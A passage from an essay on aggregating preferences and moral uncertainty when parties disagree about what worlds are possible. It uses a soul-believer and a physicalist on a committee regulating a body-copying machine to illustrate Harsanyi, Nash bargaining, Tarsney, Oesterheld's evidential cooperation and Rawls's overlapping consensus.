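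Ada might give the more modest answer that she wants Ben to tell her if the local medium is a fraud or the builder is overcharging for the tomb, but not to try to argue her out of her faith. Ben may ask for the same in return. The cousins would then correct each other's mistakes about mediums and builders but keep their credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in the spirits.

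## How can preferences be combined when the parties share no list of possible worlds?

Ada and Ben disagree about spirits, but each can attach a credence to the same claim. Some people who disagree cannot do this. Suppose Ruth and Hugo sit on a hospital committee that must set rules for a machine that copies a person's body and mind, like the one Nora faced. Ruth believes that every patient has one soul, which no machine can copy. She thinks that if the scan destroys the original body, the soul may pass into the copy or leave this world, and she cares very much which happens. Hugo is a physicalist, so he thinks everything that exists is physical. He thinks that once the committee knows what happened to the bodies and who has the memories, there is nothing left to ask. He does not think Ruth's claim about the soul can be true or false, so he does not assign it any credence, not even zero.

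Mongin's theorem relies on comparing people's credences state by state. "The copy wakes and the soul has gone" is a state for Ruth but not for Hugo, so he has no credence to compare with hers. So the theorem doesn't imply that the committee must ignore one of them. But the committee can't use Harsanyi's theorem to decide how to count them both, because that theorem assumes everyone ranks the same lotteries over the same outcomes.

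The committee is considering three rules. A ban would forbid all copying. Free copying would let anyone be copied, even if the scan destroys the original body, and the copy would keep the patient's home and marriage. Limited copying would require the patient to consent and to survive the scan. It would also forbid hurting the copy, but the copy would inherit nothing. If the committee can't agree, the manufacturer will write the rules. Ruth and Hugo each rate these results on their own scale.

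| Result | Ruth | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 8 | 2 |
| Free copying | 3 | 9 |
| Limited copying | 6 | 6 |
| No agreement | 2 | 2 |

### Putting both pictures on one list

The committee could draw up a list that includes worlds with souls and worlds without them, and ask each member what they would want if the other were right. Ruth can answer that if there were no souls, she would want dying patients to be able to go on as copies. She rates the ban 9 if souls exist and 4 if they don't. Her credence in souls is 0.8, so her overall rating is $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8$.

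| Rule | Ruth, if souls exist | Ruth, if they don't | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Free copying | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Limited copying | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Hugo says he can't answer. Ruth could try to explain what difference a soul makes. If she means that a copy without one would feel nothing, Hugo understands her, thinks she is wrong, and can say what he would want if she were right. But if she means that the copy would feel and remember everything the patient did and still be somebody else, the question remains meaningless to him.

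The committee then has to fill in his answers. Suppose it adds the two members' utilities and uses Ruth's credence, since Hugo has none. It might give him a utility of zero for every rule in the worlds with souls. The ban then wins with 8.4, against 7.2 for limited copying and 4.8 for free copying. The committee might instead assume that souls make no difference to him and use his ordinary ratings in both kinds of world. The ban then comes last with 10, and the other two rules tie at 12. The second method seems to represent Hugo better. He cares about bodies and memories, which are on the list in either case, while the zeros ignore his preferences in worlds that carry four fifths of the probability.

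The credence is harder to supply. If the committee treats Hugo's refusal as a credence of zero and pools linearly with equal weights, it gets 0.4, and free copying wins by 14 to 12. Hugo could object to this as well, because he doesn't think "souls exist" is false. Ruth's answers may also be less reliable than they look, because she might, like Clara, lose her belief and find that she didn't know what she wanted.

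### Describing only what both accept

Another approach is to leave souls off the list and describe outcomes in terms that both members understand, such as whether the original body survives, whether a copy wakes, and what it remembers. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents might help find such terms for things that observations reveal. Ruth can then put her beliefs about the soul into her utilities. Suppose the scan destroys the body and a copy wakes. Ruth values this at 10 if the soul has passed into the copy and at 0 if it has gone. She gives the soul a 0.4 chance of passing, so the outcome on the shared list is worth 4 to her.

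For a single decision, Ruth's expected utility for each rule stays the same, provided the list includes every physical detail on which she thinks the soul's fate depends. But Hugo may see no reason to include them all. Suppose Ruth thinks the soul can pass only if the copy wakes after the original has died. The order makes no difference to what the copy remembers, so Hugo leaves it out. If she expects each order half the time, she now has to rate both procedures at 2, although one is worth 4 to her and the other nothing. The committee might then choose the one that is worth nothing to her because it takes ten minutes less. Adding the order to the list is easy in this case, because Hugo accepts that one event can happen before another and can tolerate a detail he thinks is irrelevant.

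The translated utilities also depend on beliefs that the shared list leaves out. If a theologian convinces Ruth that souls always pass into the copy, her rating rises from 4 to 10, although nothing on the list has changed. To Hugo, her tastes would seem to have shifted for no reason. A committee that had written her old ratings into a long-term policy would no longer represent her.

### Bargaining over the rules themselves

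Ruth and Hugo can rate the rules without agreeing on any list of worlds. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose between options using only such ratings. His method needs a disagreement point $d$, which is what happens if the talks fail. Here the manufacturer would write the rules, which is worth 2 to each member. The Nash solution is the option $a$ that gives the largest product of gains over that point:

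$$\bigl(u_R(a) - u_R(d)\bigr) \times \bigl(u_H(a) - u_H(d)\bigr)$$

The table compares these products with simple sums. In the last two columns, Hugo has doubled all his numbers, including the one for no agreement. This doesn't change what he would choose, just as measuring a room in half-metres doesn't change its size.

| Rule | Product | Sum | Product, Hugo doubled | Sum, Hugo doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
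| Ban (8, 2) | 6 × 0 = 0 | 10 | 6 × 0 = 0 | 12 |
| Free copying (3, 9) | 1 × 7 = 7 | 12 | 1 × 14 = 14 | 21 |
| Limited copying (6, 6) | 4 × 4 = 16 | 12 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 18 |

Free copying and limited copying had equal sums before the doubling, but free copying has the larger sum after it. The doubling doesn't change the ranking by product, which limited copying leads both times, so the committee doesn't have to find a common scale for saved souls and saved memories.

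Nash proved that only his solution meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) set out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Rescaling one party's utilities must not change the result. No available option may be better than the chosen one for one party and at least as good for the other. Parties in symmetrical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that would not have been chosen must not change the result.

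The committee's case shows how the conditions work together. The three rules give gains of (6, 0), (1, 7) and (4, 4), and neither these pairs nor any lottery between them adds up to more than 8. If Ruth and Hugo could divide up to 8 units of gain however they liked, their positions would be symmetrical. They would therefore gain equally, and if they wasted nothing, each would gain 4. The committee's problem is this larger one without the divisions that the three rules and their lotteries cannot produce. The division of 4 each remains, so it must still be the result.

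The outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point. If a clinic abroad were willing to copy anyone, a failure to agree might be worth 5.5 to Hugo instead of 2. He would then refuse the ban, and free copying would beat limited copying, with a product of $1 \times 3.5 = 3.5$ against $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. If the hospital already had a ban that stayed in force until the committee agreed to change it, Ruth would lose from any change and could block it. Nash's method takes these fallbacks as given, whether or not they are fair.

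The parties must also understand the rules in the same way. If Hugo thinks the copy is the patient and Ruth thinks it isn't, "The patient must consent to any further copying" is not yet a rule both can follow.

### Several moral theories in one mind

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem on her own. The best-known answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. She scores each option by how strongly each theory recommends it, then averages the scores, weighting each by her credence in the theory. This requires the theories to share a common scale, and many philosophers doubt that they do.

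In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is giving away her fortune. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory that reverses those values. If $d$ per cent of the money goes to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

$$0.6\,(100 + 4d) + 0.4\,(500 - 4d) = 260 + 0.8d$$

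so she should spend everything on deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it more attractive to divide the money 60 to 40. They imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in it. The representatives may make contracts, and if they make none, each spends its share as it likes. That is the disagreement point. In this example no contract would benefit both, so the money is divided 60 to 40.

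Sometimes a contract between the theories' representatives helps. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. Let $f$, $c$ and $m$ be the shares of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. Her donations are worth $10f - 10c + 3m$ on the first theory and $-10f + 10c + 3m$ on the second. If each representative spends half the money on its favourite cause, the two donations cancel out and both theories score 0. If all the money goes to malaria nets, both score 3, and no other division gives a larger product of the two scores.

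When the options can't be divided, each representative instead gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning the decision equals the credence in its theory. Ruth and Hugo could use the same fallback. If a coin toss decided which of them wrote the rules, Ruth would choose the ban and Hugo free copying, so each would expect 5.5. Limited copying gives them 6 each, so they would agree to it before the toss. But sometimes no contract is better than the lottery. If Jane had a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, she would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds that plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. The paper also offers a version in which she does whatever the lottery would most probably have chosen.

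Suppose Ruth tells a committee that the fate of a soul is a billion times more important than anything on earth. If the committee adds its members' utilities, her ratings will settle every question. If it multiplies them, scaling all of hers up by a billion does not change how the options rank. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this scale invariance as a virtue. In their example, a donor is almost certain that she should save a child's life with malaria nets, but she also has a tiny credence in a religion on which the "Against Hell Foundation" saves souls from damnation. With the product, the religion does not dictate her decision. The drawback is that if one party really does have far more at stake than the other, the product does not reflect the difference.

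The parties can recover some of this information by bargaining over several decisions at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny is evenly split between two theories and faces two decisions. One theory slightly favours killing one person over letting two die, and strongly favours spending a million dollars on preventing human extinction over spending it on homeless people. The other strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours spending the money on homeless people. If Jenny bargains over both decisions together, the result follows each theory on the decision where its preference is stronger. If she takes them separately, each bargain ends in an even lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any choice of package short of a plan for her whole life seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that her options are the plans she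 can decide on now, which would include this package but not a whole-life plan. That seems reasonable for one person with two decisions, but it helps a committee less, because a committee can put almost anything on its agenda.

### When a party has no numbers

Nash's method requires a measure of how much better one option is than another. Ruth may only rank the rules, or hold only that destroying a body with a soul is forbidden. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, considers how to combine moral theories that differ in this way. All the theories assess the same options, but some assign them numbers, some only rank them, and some only divide them into permitted and forbidden.

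One approach adds structure to the sparser theories. If Ruth ranks the ban first, limited copying second and free copying third, the committee can score each rule by the number of rules below it minus the number above, which gives 2, 0 and −2. Tarsney objects that the extra information is made up, and that irrelevant options can change it. Suppose someone proposes two more rules that nobody wants, and Ruth ranks both between limited and free copying. The scores of the original three become 4, 2 and −4. The gap between limited and free copying is now three times the gap between the ban and limited copying, although Ruth's view of the three has not changed.

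Removing structure from the richer theories can itself lead to choices that are worse according to every theory. Tarsney imagines three equally probable theories and three separate decisions. In each decision, one option yields a gain of 1 according to two of the theories, and the other yields a gain of 10 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. If the agent ignores the sizes of the gains and follows the majority, the total gain is 2 according to every theory. The opposite choices would have yielded 10 according to every theory.

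Tarsney tentatively prefers to combine theories of the same kind first and remove structure only afterwards, an approach he calls the least bad of the three. In his example, Betty can save five people by shooting and destroying a runaway truck, but this would kill its innocent driver and destroy a load of great art. She has a credence of 0.3 in a theory that counts only pleasure, which values shooting at −30 and not shooting at −100. She also has a credence of 0.3 in a theory that counts beauty as well as pleasure, which values shooting at −230 and not shooting at −100. Weighted by her credences, shooting scores −78 and not shooting −60, so the two theories' combined credence of 0.6 counts against shooting. Two other theories only classify acts as permitted or not. One, with credence 0.25, requires her to shoot, and the other, with credence 0.15, forbids it. This brings the total against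 shooting to 0.75. If she had counted the four theories one by one, shooting would have won by 0.55 to 0.45. The result can depend on which theories she combines first, so Tarsney suggests grouping those for which the same method of combination is best.

### A compromise between agents who never meet

The distant agents in Oesterheld's paper cannot bargain, because they have no way to communicate. He argues that if they reason alike, each one's decision to compromise is evidence that the others will do the same. They therefore need a compromise that each can work out alone. His proposal is that they all maximise the same weighted sum,

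$$u^*(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

where $a_j$ is what agent $j$ does and no weight $\lambda_i$ is negative. The form follows from the Pareto principle by a version of Harsanyi's theorem. Because an outcome is just a list of what everyone does, the agents don't need a common view of what else the world contains. They do need to share probabilities, as Harsanyi's group did.

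Each agent can often maximise its own part of the sum without knowing what the others are doing. This works if the effect of its actions on everyone's utility doesn't depend on what the others do. It fails when an agent wants someone, somewhere, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a second proof would add nothing to that agent's utility.

Choosing the weights is the difficult part. Oesterheld argues that agents should not give their own values extra weight. Suppose two agents can each take 10 units for themselves or give 11 to the other. If each counts its own utility 1.2 times as heavily, both keep their 10, when they could both have had 11. He is moderately confident that every biased compromise wastes something in this way, but has not proved it.

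Equal weights need a common scale. Setting everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0 would make some agents better off not taking part, because an agent who cares mostly about something almost never achievable would nearly always lose to one whose wishes are easy to advance. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. This also involves comparing utilities, but a mistake in the comparison only divides the gains unevenly, and everybody still gains something. Such weights don't always exist. If three people share two flavours of cake, a weighted sum gives each flavour entirely to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, so somebody gets no cake unless there is a tie. For Ruth and Hugo, a weighted sum picks limited copying if her weight is between one and two times his.

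New information can also make the agreed weights look unfair. Suppose one agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other the reverse. A machine will make only one flavour, and each is equally likely. Each agent can press a button that sends one cake to itself or a button that sends 1.2 cakes to the other. With equal weights, whoever prefers the flavour gets all 2.2 cakes, so each agent's expected utility is $0.5 \times 4.4 = 2.2$, compared with 1.5 if both sent cake to themselves. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing and would like new weights. Before learning the flavour, both agents would have wanted to rule out changing the weights, so Oesterheld recommends committing to the original ones.

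All this depends on how closely the agents' decisions are linked. In the choice between keeping 10 and giving 11, if your decision to give raises the chance that the other agent gives by only 0.5, you gain 5.5 on average and lose 10. Oesterheld answers that a large universe contains a great many agents, so weak links to many of them could matter as much as strong links to a few. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea can guide humans or early AI systems, and probably doubts that it can guide advanced superintelligences. On his model of decision-making, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, your decision to compromise is mostly evidence about agents who already want what you want and have little to trade. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update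 your cause prio* adds that we have hardly any idea what the other agents value. *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* includes uncertainty about the others' values in a formal bargaining problem, but leaves technical and philosophical questions open. Ruth and Hugo avoid these difficulties because they can ask each other what they want and sign an agreement.

### Agreement without shared reasons

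In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons that come from their own view. One citizen may support religious freedom because she thinks God wants only faith that people give freely, and another because he values personal independence. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a bargain that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. He was writing about the basic principles of a society, not hospital rules, but his distinction also applies to the parts of the limited rule.

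Ruth and Hugo would both forbid hurting a copy, Ruth because she thinks God may have given it a soul, and Hugo because he thinks it is a person who feels pain. Neither gives anything up by agreeing to this part of the rule, and neither would repeal it after gaining a majority. Other parts are concessions, since Hugo would let copies inherit if he could, and Ruth would stop the copying.

Mongin might object that an observer can't accept both of their reasons for protecting copies, any more than she could accept both cousins' reasons for the rite. But one of the cousins loses 5 from the rite whether or not spirits exist, while Ruth and Hugo each get something they want whether or not souls exist. Ruth would want to prevent suffering even if there were no souls, and Hugo would still have protected the copies he wanted to protect if there were. Their agreement would be spurious if Ruth cared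 only about not offending God and would resent the effort if she learned that God didn't exist. The committee can check by asking her whether she would still support the protection if Hugo were right. Hugo can't answer the same question about Ruth's view, but his support doesn't depend on souls, so he has no reason to withdraw it.

The limited rule as a whole passes the same check. It is worth 6 to both Ruth and Hugo whether or not souls exist, so each gains 4 over no agreement. A bargain can therefore avoid spurious unanimity even if some of its terms are only a truce.

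An overlapping consensus may not extend to new cases, because the different reasons that support a rule can lead to different conclusions there. If the manufacturer offers copies that run on a computer and have no bodies, Hugo will want to protect them for the same reason as before. Ruth may doubt that God gives souls to software, in which case the committee will have to bargain again.
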